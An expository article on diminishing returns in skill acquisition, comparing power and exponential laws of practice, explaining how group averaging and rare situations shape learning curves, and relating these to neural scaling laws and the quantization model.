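# Diminishing Returns in Skill Acquisition and the Limits of Incremental Self-Improvement

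## What diminishing returns in skill means

Diminishing returns in skill acquisition means that each unit of practice improves performance less than the one before. People who take up typing, a language or a surgical technique usually improve quickly in the first weeks and slowly after that. Psychologists have known about this pattern for more than a century. Thorndike (1921), in *The Psychology of Learning*, gave it the heading "Rapid Early Rise and General Negative Acceleration in Improvement". Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces similar curves in other fields. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction with every doubling of total output, and over the past decade researchers have found curves of the same family in the training of artificial neural networks.

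Popular writing on self-improvement assumes nearly the opposite, that gains grow over time. In *Atomic Habits*, Clear (2018) writes that someone who gets 1% better every day ends the year about 37 times better. The arithmetic is right, though 38 would be closer (1.01 to the power 365 is 37.78). The total gets this large because each day's gain is 1% of the previous day's level, so the steps keep growing, and the last day adds about 37 times as much as the first. If every day added 1% of the starting level instead, the year's gain would be a tenth of the size. Farnam Street's *Tiny Gains. Massive Results* applies the same reasoning to wisdom at 5% a year, which doubles it in a little under 15 years.

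Gentner (1982), in *The Development of Typewriting Skill*, followed eight high-school students through a beginners' typing class. The slowest typed 13 words per minute in the fourth week and 25 in the eighth, an improvement of about 2.4% a day, more than twice Clear's rate. Gentner pointed out that this could not last, because on the same trend the student would reach 113 words per minute after a year and 370 after four, while the fastest professional in his study typed 112.

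Gentner (1984), in *Expertise in Typewriting*, quotes norms for typing courses that show how gains tend to slow. The median student typed 38 words per minute after one year of high-school classes and 44 after two, so the second year added 6 words per minute, half of what the slow beginner had gained in four weeks. Business-school graduates reached 56, but they were a different group, training for office jobs. Experts cannot be gaining even 12 words per minute a year. A business-school graduate who started work at 56 and improved at that rate would overtake Gentner's fastest professional within five years, and most typists never reach that speed.

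So 1% a day is no fantasy for a beginner. The two pictures part company over whether the percentage holds up.

### The vocabulary of practice

A *skill* is a learned ability to do a kind of task, such as parallel parking. *Practice* is doing the task, whether or not the person is trying to improve, so the daily drive to work counts as practice at driving. A *learning curve* plots performance against amount of practice. For example, someone could time every attempt at a Rubik's cube and plot the times in order. A steep curve means fast improvement, although in everyday speech a "steep learning curve" means that a subject is hard to learn.

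The *marginal gain* is the improvement from one more unit of practice, such as the seconds that the fiftieth attempt at the cube takes off the time. The phrase has another meaning in sport. Clear recounts that Dave Brailsford, the performance director of British Cycling, used it for 1% improvements in many separate things, from tyre grip to the riders' pillows.

*Easy gains* are improvements that take little effort for their size, such as when a home cook starts sharpening the knife. People tend to make them first. How common they are depends on the activity. In *Some reasons to work on productivity and velocity*, Luu finds that easy gains are fairly common in how fast people carry out their work but scarce in having better ideas.

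An *asymptote* is the level that a learning curve approaches but does not pass while conditions stay the same. For example, a cyclist's commute time may approach 20 minutes but never drop below it on the same bike and through the same traffic lights. Clarke and Hunt describe such curves using three numbers for the starting point, the rate of change and the asymptote. A *plateau* is a stretch of practice without measurable improvement, after which improvement may resume. A swimmer's lap time, for instance, may stay the same all winter and then fall in spring after a coach corrects the stroke.

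*Compounding* is growth in which each gain makes later gains larger or faster. For example, a child who becomes a better reader gets through more books and learns words from them that make the next book easier.

### Smaller gains, no gains, and gains not worth having

"Diminishing returns" can mean that gains get smaller, that they stop, or that they are not worth the resources they require. Writers often shift from one meaning to another. In *Skill Acquisition Curves and Military Training*, Lane (1986) does so within a sentence, writing that over-long training raises skill only slightly "and thus is a waste of resources". The conclusion may be true of a particular course, but it needs a premise about what slight improvements are worth.

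A learner whose gains keep shrinking may or may not have a ceiling. If the first week of practice adds 1 point to a score, the second half a point, the third a quarter, and each later week half as much as the week before, the total never reaches 2. If the weekly gains are instead 1, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total has no upper limit, although it takes 12,367 weeks, well over two centuries, to pass 10. After three weeks the two scores are 1.75 and 1.83, too close for an ordinary test to distinguish. Keith and Ericsson (2007), in *A Deliberate Practice Account of Typing Proficiency in Everyday Typists*, attribute the pattern without a ceiling to traditional theories of skill, in which speed can in principle keep improving indefinitely, by smaller and smaller amounts, once a task has become automatic.

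It is hard to tell whether gains have stopped, because a small gain and no gain can look the same in a noisy score. In *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of the aeroplane-tracking tests that armed forces use for selection, people did not score significantly higher on their sixth attempt than on their fifth. The researchers still doubted that anyone had peaked, because scores had risen slightly. They fitted curves to estimate where performance was heading.

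Even when improvement has really stopped, the person may be on a plateau rather than at a limit. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, distinguishes the two because their remedies differ, and contrasts real limits with "spurious" ones. Matuschak gives an old example in *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop*. In 1896 Gustav Aschaffenburg reported that experienced typesetters got faster each day when given a daily speed test, with no other inducement. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the test, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that years at the trade had already brought them to their limit.

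Lu, Marghetis and Yang (2022), in *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning*, modelled a learner whose skill levels off on a task of constant difficulty and improves again when the task gets harder. Their everyday examples of constant difficulty are lifting the same weight and playing cards against an unchanging computer opponent. The levelling-off is partly built into the model, which assumes that people learn only from tasks beyond their present skill. But the model does show how a learner can stop improving well short of any personal limit.

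Whether an improvement is worth the effort depends on what the learner wants, which a learning curve doesn't show. In *Tell the difference between diminishing returns and compounding growth*, Chua types a little over 100 words per minute and sees small benefit in retraining to reach 150, because thinking would then be the bottleneck. Chua contrasts this with writing, where learning to ask questions and organise thoughts makes further effort more rewarding. Cooking can be worth years of study for someone who enjoys it, while a few simple recipes are enough for someone who only needs to eat.

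Training programmes make a similar distinction when they set a pass standard. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* separates the competency threshold, an agreed minimum level of proficiency, from the upper asymptote. It warns that the threshold may have no connection to the asymptote or to the point where learning gets harder, so a trainee can pass while still improving quickly.

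Small gains can also be worth a great deal. A tenth of a second may decide an Olympic medal, so a cycling team will pay for wind-tunnel time that would make no sense for a commuter. Some skills also become valuable only late in learning. A comment on *a lot of skill ceilings are much higher than you might think* describes skills that yield almost nothing below a critical level and start to compound above it. A student who knows only fifty words of a foreign language cannot hold a conversation, however quickly they learned them. Lane had hoped to find the point at which military courses should end, but concluded that existing learning curves could not supply it. The curves had a regular general shape, but their numerical values varied too widely between tasks.

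### How the measure changes the answer

Suppose that a month of practice cuts a task from 60 minutes to 30, and that each further month halves the time again.

| | Minutes per task | Minutes saved that month | Tasks per hour | Increase that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | – | 1 | – |
| After month 1 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| After month 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| After month 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 4 |

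Whether returns diminish depends on how they are measured. When a learner's speed doubles every month, each month saves fewer minutes per task than the last but adds more tasks per hour, while the ratio of improvement stays constant. The right measure depends on the purpose. A clerk who does the task once a day cares about the minutes saved, and one who does it all day cares about the tasks per hour.

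Even perfect compounding can look like diminishing returns. Someone who cut the time for an hour-long task by 1% every day would need about a minute and a half by the end of the year, roughly a 39-fold increase in speed. The first day's improvement would save 36 seconds, and the last day's would save less than one.

Novikov makes a related point about curves that approach a limit. If each attempt closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between a learner's time per task and its minimum, the gains in time shrink from the first attempt onwards. Plotted as speeds, the same results form an S-shaped curve, with gains that grow until the time has fallen to twice its minimum and then shrink. Novikov attributes the S-shape to the scale, not to how the person learns. A pass mark can have the same effect. A learner driver may improve steadily for months but keep failing the test, then pass after one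 more week of ordinary progress.

How quickly returns appear to diminish also depends on how practice is measured. *The Learning Curve Equation*, Thurstone's 1919 monograph, distinguishes curves plotted against time from curves plotted against amount of work. A typist who speeds up types more pages in each hour of practice, so the gain per page falls faster than the gain per hour.

The shape of a learning curve also depends on what is measured. *The Learning Curve of Endoscopic Lumbar Interbody Fusion*, a review of how surgeons learn a spinal operation, notes that some studies suggest several plateaus, depending on the outcome measured. Typing speed averages over keystrokes that improve by different amounts. Gentner found that, from the slowest student to the fastest professional, the interval between two letters typed by different hands fell by a factor of 12, while the interval within a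 double letter fell by a factor of only 3.

The typist's slowdown is still real. Returns diminish more slowly on measures of speed, such as words per minute, but the gains in Gentner's figures shrink even on that measure, both in words and in percentages. Clear attaches no unit to "better", so a 37-fold improvement cannot be checked against typing data, or any other data, until someone specifies one.

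### Why learning slows

Several causes can bend a learning curve, and they lead to different futures.

Learners master common situations first, so later progress depends on how often rare cases appear or a teacher can stage them. Once a learner has used up the obvious methods, better ones get harder to find, and progress comes in jumps that each take more searching. If one weak part of a task holds back the rest, working on that part can bring fast gains again. A learner may also have nearly reached the limit of one method, in which case switching to another may lower performance at first and later raise it above its earlier level. Bodies and equipment also set limits that more practice of the same kind will not lift, such as the mechanics of an expert typist's fingers. Learners also forget, and one who loses as much between sessions as each session adds will not improve until practice becomes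 more frequent or memory more durable.

The curve alone seldom reveals the cause. Novikov shows that three distinct mechanisms can produce learning curves with indistinguishable shapes, and argues that the shape mainly reflects how often different situations occur, and only secondarily the learner. To tell the causes apart, an observer needs other evidence, such as which mistakes persist, which part of the task takes the most time, and how much performance drops after a break.

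## How fast one skill improves with practice

Psychologists have argued for decades over which formula best describes a learning curve, with a power law and an exponential law as the main candidates. Returns diminish from the first attempt under both, and they can be hard to tell apart over a few dozen attempts. They differ in how fast returns diminish, and so in how much a practised person still has to gain.

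### Two laws of practice

The *power law of practice* is

T = A + B·N^(−b)

and the *exponential law of practice* is

T = A + B·e^(−aN).

T is the time a person takes on the Nth trial. A is the asymptote, measured here as a time. B is the time that practice can remove, counted from trial 1 in the power law and from an imaginary trial 0 in the exponential law. The numbers b and a set the speed of learning, and e is about 2.718.

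Someone who begins at 100 seconds and has an asymptote of 20 has a gap of 80 seconds to close. Under the exponential law, every trial closes the same share of the remaining gap. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* gives the example of a learner who learns 20% of what is left on each trial. At that rate, the first trial saves 16 seconds, the second 12.8 and the third about 10. The learner closes half the gap in a little over three trials and half of the rest in about three more. After twenty trials, the gap is less than a second.

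Under the power law, each trial closes a smaller share of the remaining gap than the one before. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) compares the power and exponential laws by their *relative learning rate*, which is the current rate of improvement divided by the improvement still available. Under the exponential law, this rate equals a at every trial. Under the power law, it equals b/N, where N is the trial number, so at trial 100 it is a tenth of its value at trial 10.

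The table follows a power-law learner with A = 0, b = 0.3 and a first attempt of 100 seconds.

| Trial | Time (seconds) | Share of the time that the next trial removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.03% |

Each tenfold increase in practice halves the time. The first halving takes 9 more trials, the next takes 90 and the one after that takes 900. This means the time falls by about 19% whenever the number of trials doubles. Wright noticed a similar regularity in aircraft factories. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, these points lie on a straight line because the asymptote, A, is set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. Real tasks always take some time, and with a positive A the line flattens towards the right.

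Lu and colleagues derive both the exponential law and the power law from one model of a learner working on a task of constant difficulty. If the rate of learning depends only on how far the learner's skill falls short of the task, the curve is exponential. If it also depends on how much time has passed, the model can produce a power law. Suppose two people learn in the same way and fall equally far short of the task, but one has practised ten times as long. Under the exponential law they will improve equally fast from here, while under the power law the one who has practised longer will improve more slowly.

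### The case for the power law

Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, made the power law famous. They examined 15 experiments on motor skills, simple perceptual and memory decisions, complex routines and problem solving. The tasks included tracing a figure seen in a mirror, making cigars, reading inverted text and scanning a display for a target. They averaged each data set over its participants and found that a power function fitted all 15 better than an exponential did. The power function usually accounted for at least 90% of the variation in performance times.

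Because such different activities seemed to follow one formula, psychologists began to treat it as a fact that a theory of skill had to explain. Several influential theories were designed to produce it. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) describes one, a computer model that improved at a task with 1,023 possible responses by combining small familiar patterns into larger ones.

People seldom start from nothing, and Newell and Rosenbloom also proposed a version of the law that allows for earlier experience:

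T = A + B·(N + P)^(−b)

Here P is the practice a person had before the experiment began, and it changes the shape of the curve considerably. With P = 0, the relative learning rate falls a hundredfold between trial 1 and trial 100. With P = 100, it only halves, because those trials are effectively the learner's 101st and 200th. Evans and colleagues note that a power function with a large P can partly mimic an exponential. The exponential law doesn't need P, because prior practice reduces B but leaves the curve exponential.

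### Averages and individuals

All 15 of those comparisons used averages over groups of people. *The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) fitted both formulas to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments, keeping people and conditions separate. The tasks included visual search, memory search, mental arithmetic, counting and motor learning. The exponential fitted better for most individuals, and Heathcote and his colleagues concluded that averaging had produced the power law.

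To see how this can happen, suppose three people all start at 100 seconds and follow the exponential law towards zero. On every trial the fast learner closes 50% of the remaining gap, the middle learner 10% and the slow learner 2%. The last column shows a power law with b = 0.4.

| Trial | Fast | Middle | Slow | Average | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 79 | 76 |
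| 5 | 6 | 66 | 92 | 55 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 39 | 83 | 41 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 68 | 27 | 30 |

The power law stays within 4 seconds of the group's average at all five trials, although nobody in the group follows a power law. An exponential curve that starts at 100 seconds and approaches zero misses the average by more than 12 seconds on at least one trial, whatever its rate. An exponential can fit much better if its asymptote can vary, but the best fit then puts the group's limit at roughly 30 seconds, even though all three people's times approach zero.

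The average improves more slowly over time because the slow learner accounts for a growing share of it. In the first few trials, all three people are getting faster. By trial 20, the fast learner has almost no time left to cut, and most of the remaining time is the slow learner's. The average falls by 21% from trial 1 to trial 2 but by only 3% from trial 20 to trial 21, although each person's own time falls by a constant percentage per trial.

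The average of three people's exponential curves does not resemble a power law for long. By trial 100 the average is under 5 seconds, while the power law is still at 16. The average for a larger group with a wide spread of learning rates can stay close to a power law much longer. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like shape with a long tail on one side, the average of the exponential curves is exactly a power function with a term for prior practice.

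*Strategies in Skill Acquisition* (Anglim, 2011) reports three studies, with 63, 154 and 154 participants, in which people repeatedly edited text on a computer. A power function fit the group's times better than an exponential function, but when Anglim fitted individuals separately, the exponential was significantly better in two of the three studies.

This is good evidence that a group's curve can misrepresent how a person learns. But a single person's curve can be an average too. Gentner's typing speeds, for example, combined keystrokes that improved by very different amounts. If the time for each kind of keystroke fell exponentially at its own rate, the total time for a page could still follow something close to a power law. The slowdown would then be real for the typist, whose time per page would fall by a smaller proportion with each equal amount of practice.

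The exponential law may therefore fit the components of a skill, while the power law fits some whole skills. Novikov observes that researchers almost always use power laws for complex activities, which is consistent with his view that a curve's shape mainly reflects the learner's environment. But complexity alone does not determine which law fits, since Anglim's individual editors tended to follow exponentials even though editing text involves several components.

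### Slow starts

Both laws predict the largest gain on the first trial, so neither fits learners who barely improve at first, then speed up, and later slow down. This can happen when people begin by working out each answer and later come to remember it. In one laboratory task, people check statements such as "F + 9 = O" by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions, they remember that the statement is true without counting.

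Evans and colleagues added a delay to the exponential law:

T = A + B·(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(aN))

The new number τ (tau) sets the length of the slow start. When τ is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential law. With a = 0.2 and τ = 20, 92% of the gap remains after 5 trials, 77% after 10, 52% after 15, 28% after 20 and 5% after 30. The gain from each block of five trials grows from 8% of the original gap to 15% and then 25%, before it starts to shrink. With the same a and τ = 0, the first five trials would close 63% of the gap.

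The relative learning rate rises with practice under the delayed exponential, whereas it falls under the power law. In this example, the delayed exponential's rate begins at a/(τ + 1), about 1% per trial, and rises towards a, or 20%. A trainer who saw only the first ten trials might conclude that the learner had little talent for the task, just before the learner's fastest improvement.

Evans and colleagues wanted to rule out two other explanations for the 2000 result. The exponential might have fit better because it was more flexible, since two formulas with the same number of adjustable quantities can still differ in how many shapes they can take. A slow start would also hurt the power law's fit more, because a power function drops steeply at the beginning. They therefore fitted the power and exponential laws, each with and without a delay, and judged the four formulas by how well they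 were expected to predict data left out of the fit. Their Bayesian method estimated a separate curve for each person and used the group's data to constrain implausible estimates, which pooled information without averaging the curves.

They applied it to 17 data sets from the earlier study. The delayed exponential came out best in 11, the ordinary exponential in 4, the delayed power law in 2 and the ordinary power law in none. Support for the delay was strong in nine of the 11 data sets where the delayed exponential was best. Both data sets where the delayed power law was best came from mental arithmetic, and one of those results was very tentative.

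Evans and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to keep using power functions for practice effects. However, their study is a better analysis of old data rather than an independent replication, and the 2000 paper's three authors all took part in it. It also covers only laboratory tasks in which seconds or fractions of a second count, and it analyzed only the times of correct answers. On a further data set, in which most learning series contained a sudden jump, the delayed exponential again outperformed the other functions, but Evans and colleagues judged its fit inadequate. People sometimes reverted to a slow method after finding a fast one, which no smooth curve captures.

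### Practice outside the laboratory

Online training programs now record far more practice than any laboratory could arrange. Participants choose when to play, and some take breaks of several months. In *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) followed 39,157 people over five years on two games from Lumosity, a commercial brain-training platform. They measured performance by the number of correct decisions in a game.

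Scores rose quickly and then slowly with the number of games played, much as they do in laboratories. When plotted by date, they formed a sawtooth pattern, as people improved sharply within a session, did worse at the start of the next one and recovered within a few games. Performance in the first game was down by about 20% after a break of 100 days and by about 50% after 400 days. A single exponential curve cannot produce these drops, because it depends only on how many games a person has played.

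Kumar and colleagues then added a second, faster kind of learning. The slow kind is lasting skill. The fast kind is readiness for the task, such as attention and familiarity with the controls, and it builds up during a session and fades afterwards. In their formula the score is

y = A − U·(e^(−λj) + τ·e^(−βk))

where j counts all the games played so far and k counts games within the current session, both starting from 0. A is again the limit, U is the size of the possible gain from skill, and λ and β are the rates of slow and fast learning. This τ has nothing to do with the delay above, and sets the size of the warm-up effect.

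With the values that Kumar and colleagues use for illustration (A = 75, U = 30, λ = 0.05, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.2), a player scores 39 in the first game and 56 in the tenth. If the second session starts with the eleventh game, the score drops to 51 in that game and is back above 56 by the thirteenth, although the player's lasting skill improves throughout.

This version still treats a night's rest and a year's absence alike. In the model that Kumar and colleagues came to prefer, longer breaks cause a greater loss of readiness but leave the underlying skill intact, which explains why people recover so fast even after two years away. This also affects measurements of diminishing returns. Scores in the first game of each session rose more over the months than scores in the second or third, so the same people seem to improve faster or slower depending on which game the researcher counts.

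In *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) also used Lumosity data to compare the two laws. They trained a neural network to estimate each player's mastery of six skills, then fitted formulas to those estimates. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each formula accounts for.

| Skill | Power law | Exponential |
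|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.850 | 0.809 |
| Flexibility | 0.841 | 0.850 |
| Language | 0.527 | 0.477 |
| Maths | 0.202 | 0.115 |
| Memory | 0.829 | 0.885 |
| Reasoning | 0.605 | 0.265 |

The power law fit better for four skills and the exponential for two, but this is weak evidence against the exponential law for individuals. Liu and colleagues fitted one formula per skill to all learners together, so the averaging problem may arise again. Their fitted exponentials for language and maths also have positive exponents, so they describe gains that grow forever with practice, whereas the exponential law of practice describes a shrinking gap between performance and its limit. Neither formula explains much for maths, and the two are practically tied for flexibility.

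Liu and colleagues also ran the four models of Kumar and colleagues on their own data. The simple exponential accounted for 44% of the variation overall, while the preferred model, with two kinds of learning and readiness that fades over a break, accounted for 50%. Both teams used the same platform, so these results are weak evidence about surgery or chess. Still, they suggest that when people practise on their own schedule, forecasts can be more accurate if they include when people last practised as well as how often.

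### How much improvement is left

Suppose that between trials 1 and 10 a learner closes half of the gap to their best possible performance. Under the exponential law, the remaining gap will halve by trial 19 and again by trial 28. Under the power law, those two halvings will come at trials 100 and 1,000. By trial 100, the exponential learner has less than a thousandth of the original gap left and may as well stop, unless tiny gains are valuable. The power-law learner still has a quarter of it left, but will need another 900 trials to halve that.

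The asymptote has to be estimated from the data, and the estimate depends on which law is fitted. Evans and colleagues show this for one person who practised a complex sequence of key presses. The exponential fit gives a typical time of 1.71 seconds after extensive practice. The power fit to the same trials gives 0.11 seconds, which is implausibly fast for a whole sequence. The power fit also gives 15.9 seconds for the first trial, compared with 6.3 seconds for the exponential. A trainer who believed the power fit would conclude that this person could still get much faster.

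The two limits are not quite comparable, however, because a power-law learner takes so long to get near the asymptote. With b = 0.3, closing 90% of the original gap takes about 2,150 trials, and closing 99% takes about 4.6 million. A forecast for the next hundred or thousand trials is more useful than one for endless practice, and the two laws' predictions will usually differ less over that shorter range.

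Researchers still draw conclusions from the power law's asymptotes. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders*, a 2025 study, fits power functions to the times of young adults with and without learning disorders. The fitted asymptote is a third higher for the group with disorders. That difference may be real, but it is extrapolated beyond the observed practice, and another formula could give a different figure.

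The asymptote may not be a fixed trait of the learner either. In one version of Novikov's model, people can forget what they have mastered, and their performance settles where learning and forgetting balance. If w is the probability of mastering a situation and u the probability of forgetting it, the final level is w/(w + u). With w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, the learner can eventually handle 75% of situations. Halving u raises that to 86%, with w unchanged.

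Learners can roughly test the two laws against their own records without guessing the asymptote. Under the exponential law, the gains from equal blocks of practice shrink by a constant factor, such as 40, 20, 10 and 5 seconds. Under the power law, they shrink by less each time. In the example with b = 0.3, the four equal blocks between trials 1 and 41 save 51, 8.6, 4.4 and 2.9 seconds, so the second gain is a sixth of the first, but the fourth is about two-thirds of the third. The later gains matter most for the comparison, but they are also the ones that day-to-day variation can most easily obscure.

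Both forecasts also assume that the learner keeps doing the same task. Novikov applies such curves only to repeated trials in which the external conditions and the goal stay constant. A typist who switches to a different keyboard or starts practising on harder texts begins a new curve, and the old records cannot show where it will level off.

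## Why common situations are mastered before rare ones

A new taxi driver learns the way to the central station within days, because passengers keep asking for it, but may work for years before anyone asks for a chapel on the edge of town. The routes that make up most of the work come up soonest, so the driver improves quickly at first and slowly later, even if every route is equally easy to learn.

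Novikov builds a general model on this idea, in which the slowdown in learning follows from how often each situation comes up. Many earlier theories included the slowdown as an assumption.

### From situations to a learning curve

Suppose a job consists of separate situations, and situation k comes up with probability p_k each time. In the simplest version of the model, the learner masters a situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. The *learning level* is the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation. A driver who knows the way for 70% of trips has a learning level of 0.7, regardless of how many routes those trips involve.

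The chance that situation k does not come up in one encounter is 1 − p_k. If encounters are independent, the chance that it has not come up in any of t encounters is (1 − p_k)^t, and in that case the learner has not mastered it. The next encounter brings situation k with probability p_k, so the chance that it brings situation k and catches the learner unprepared is p_k(1 − p_k)^t. Adding this up over all situations gives the unmastered share of the job, and the learning level is the rest:

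L(t) = 1 − Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^t

A job might involve five situations, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The table shows how much each contributes to the unmastered share.

| Situation | At the start | After 1 encounter | After 4 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Probability 1/4 | 25% | 18.8% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Probability 1/8 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
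| The two with probability 1/16 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Whole job | 100% | 66% | 28% | 6% |

The first encounter cuts the unmastered share of the job by 34 percentage points. The next three cut it by about 13 points each, and the twelve after that by less than 2 points each. The learner learns just as quickly throughout, but most of the later encounters involve familiar situations. The two rarest situations make up an eighth of the job, but almost three-quarters of what remains unmastered after 16 encounters.

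People rarely master a situation the first time they encounter it. If each encounter teaches the situation only with probability w, the term (1 − p_k) becomes (1 − w·p_k). A learner with w = 0.1 needs roughly ten times as many encounters to reach the same level, but the long-run shape of the curve stays the same. This is why Novikov thinks the shape mainly reflects the environment.

The model measures mastery, but it can also produce the practice curves psychologists usually plot, which show the time a task takes. If a mastered situation takes 2 minutes and an unmastered one takes 12, the average time is 2 minutes plus 10 minutes times the unmastered share. This formula has the same form as the two laws of practice, with an asymptote of 2 minutes.

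### Equal frequencies and long tails

If the five situations were equally common, the unmastered share would be 80% after one encounter, 41% after four and 3% after sixteen. Each encounter would remove a fifth of what remained, which is the exponential law. With K equally common situations, the unmastered share after t encounters is (1 − 1/K)^t, or roughly e^(−t/K). Learning starts more slowly than in the uneven job, because no single situation makes up half the work, but it finishes sooner.

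A lasting power law requires a very long list of ever rarer situations, not just uneven frequencies. In the example, once only the two rarest situations matter, each encounter removes about a sixteenth of what remains, so the curve ends as an exponential. Novikov uses a *Zipf distribution*, in which p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+β)), with β > 0. A smaller β puts more of the job into rare situations.

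A rough argument gives the exponent. After t encounters, the learner has probably met most situations with a probability above 1/t. Under the Zipf distribution, the number of such situations, n, grows in proportion to t^(1/(1+β)). The situations beyond the nth have a combined probability proportional to n^(−β). Putting the two together, the unmastered share falls as t^(−α), where

α = β/(1 + β)

Novikov proves the same result with an integral. If β = 1, the second situation is a quarter as common as the first and the third a ninth as common. The exponent is then 1/2, so the learner needs four times as much practice to halve the unmastered share. That share is about 7% after 100 encounters, 3.5% after 400 and 1.7% after 1,600. If β = 0.5, the exponent is 1/3 and each halving takes eight times as much practice. The exponent is always below 1, so on a job like this, doubling the amount of practice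 never quite halves the unmastered share in the long run.

### Practising rare cases on purpose

A learner who practises by doing the job meets each situation as often as it occurs in the job. A teacher can change those proportions, and Novikov works out when that helps. If four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the job and the learner gets only two practice examples, the best plan draws them only from the two most common situations. This gives an expected learning level of 61%, compared with 57% if practice mirrors the job and 44% if all four situations are equally likely in practice. With 20 examples, making the situations equally likely gives 99.7%, while mirroring the job gives 97.6%.

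So a beginner with little time should skip rare cases, and someone with plenty of time should practise them far more often than they occur. But the calculation assumes that every failure is equally bad. Engine failures are rare, but a pilot who mishandles one may die, so flight schools have students practise them in simulators early in training.

### Chunking

Newell and Rosenbloom offered an earlier explanation of the same kind in 1981. They proposed that people learn by *chunking*, or combining familiar patterns into larger ones that they can handle as a unit. For example, a beginning reader sees t, h and e as separate letters, and later sees them as one word.

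Rosenbloom and Newell state the theory as three assumptions: people handle a chunk faster than they handle its parts separately, they acquire chunks at a constant average rate, and larger patterns recur less often. Because of the third assumption, learning slows down even though the learner keeps acquiring chunks at the same rate.

Their computer model worked on a task that the psychologist R. Seibel had given to people in the 1960s. On each trial, some of ten lights came on, in one of 1,023 possible configurations, and the person pressed the matching buttons. A particular state of two neighbouring lights, such as both on, occurred on about one trial in four, while a particular state of all ten occurred on about one in a thousand.

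Each trial took the model 13 processing cycles plus 31 for every pattern it used. A chunk that joins two patterns therefore saves 31 cycles whenever it applies. The average saving per trial is about 8 cycles for a chunk that covers two lights and 0.03 for one that covers all ten.

Over 72,633 simulated trials, the predicted times followed a power law, as Seibel's data did over a similar number. The simulation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Rosenbloom and Newell ran the full model on only nine trials, with five lights, and used a faster approximation for the rest. They also had to assume that the model formed chunks at only 1% of its opportunities. Otherwise, it would have mastered the whole task within four passes through the 1,023 configurations.

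*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) gives the same explanation for Soar, a model of human thinking that also learns by chunking. Small, useful chunks form early and save a lot of time, and new chunks become less and less likely to form.

Seibel's lights also show how much Novikov's model depends on what counts as a situation. If each configuration of lights is one situation and all are equally common, the model predicts an exponential curve, which does not match Seibel's data. The model fits better if the situations are light patterns of different sizes, because those recur at very different rates. Someone with only a list of tasks may not know which patterns the learner is picking up.

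### Scaling laws in neural networks

Machine learning researchers have arrived at the same derivation. A neural network has adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and training changes them to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. *Neural scaling laws* describe how loss falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters or of the number of training examples. The law for examples is an ordinary learning curve, while the law for parameters compares learners of different sizes.

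Improvement can be very slow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured exponent of 0.083 for parameters in Pythia, a family of language models. At that rate, doubling a model's size cuts its loss by less than 6%, and halving the loss requires a model about 4,000 times as large.

To explain such laws, Michaud and colleagues suggested that networks learn separate skills or facts, such as how to continue a sequence of numbers. They called these *quanta*. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as a power law in network size, with exponent β. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, loss falls as a power law in the number of examples,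 with exponent β/(1 + β), which is Novikov's formula. Marcus Hutter had published a similar model in 2021, in which a single example is enough.

The derivations share their main assumptions, so their agreement is unsurprising, though Novikov treats it as evidence that the regularity is general. Their agreement also doesn't show whether real text or real jobs have the required long tail.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, the network had to work out which three digits in a string of zeros and ones mattered, and whether their sum was odd or even. It made no visible progress on a subtask for a while and then learned it suddenly. It tended to learn the common subtasks first, and the total loss fell smoothly because the sudden drops came at different times. However, the loss fell faster over training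 than their theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra time than expected.

For real language, the evidence was weak. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions into clusters, each of which seemed to rely on a single skill. The cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite different exponents. On the artificial data, where the correct exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

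### Newer tests of the quantization model

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls over training steps. Michaud and colleagues found the same underestimate with their artificial data.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) argue in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that the order in which a network learns skills depends on both how frequent each skill is and how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, a network that needs to compute the eighth power of a number may do better to learn squaring first and apply it three times. Their model therefore ranks each skill by its frequency divided by its current difficulty.

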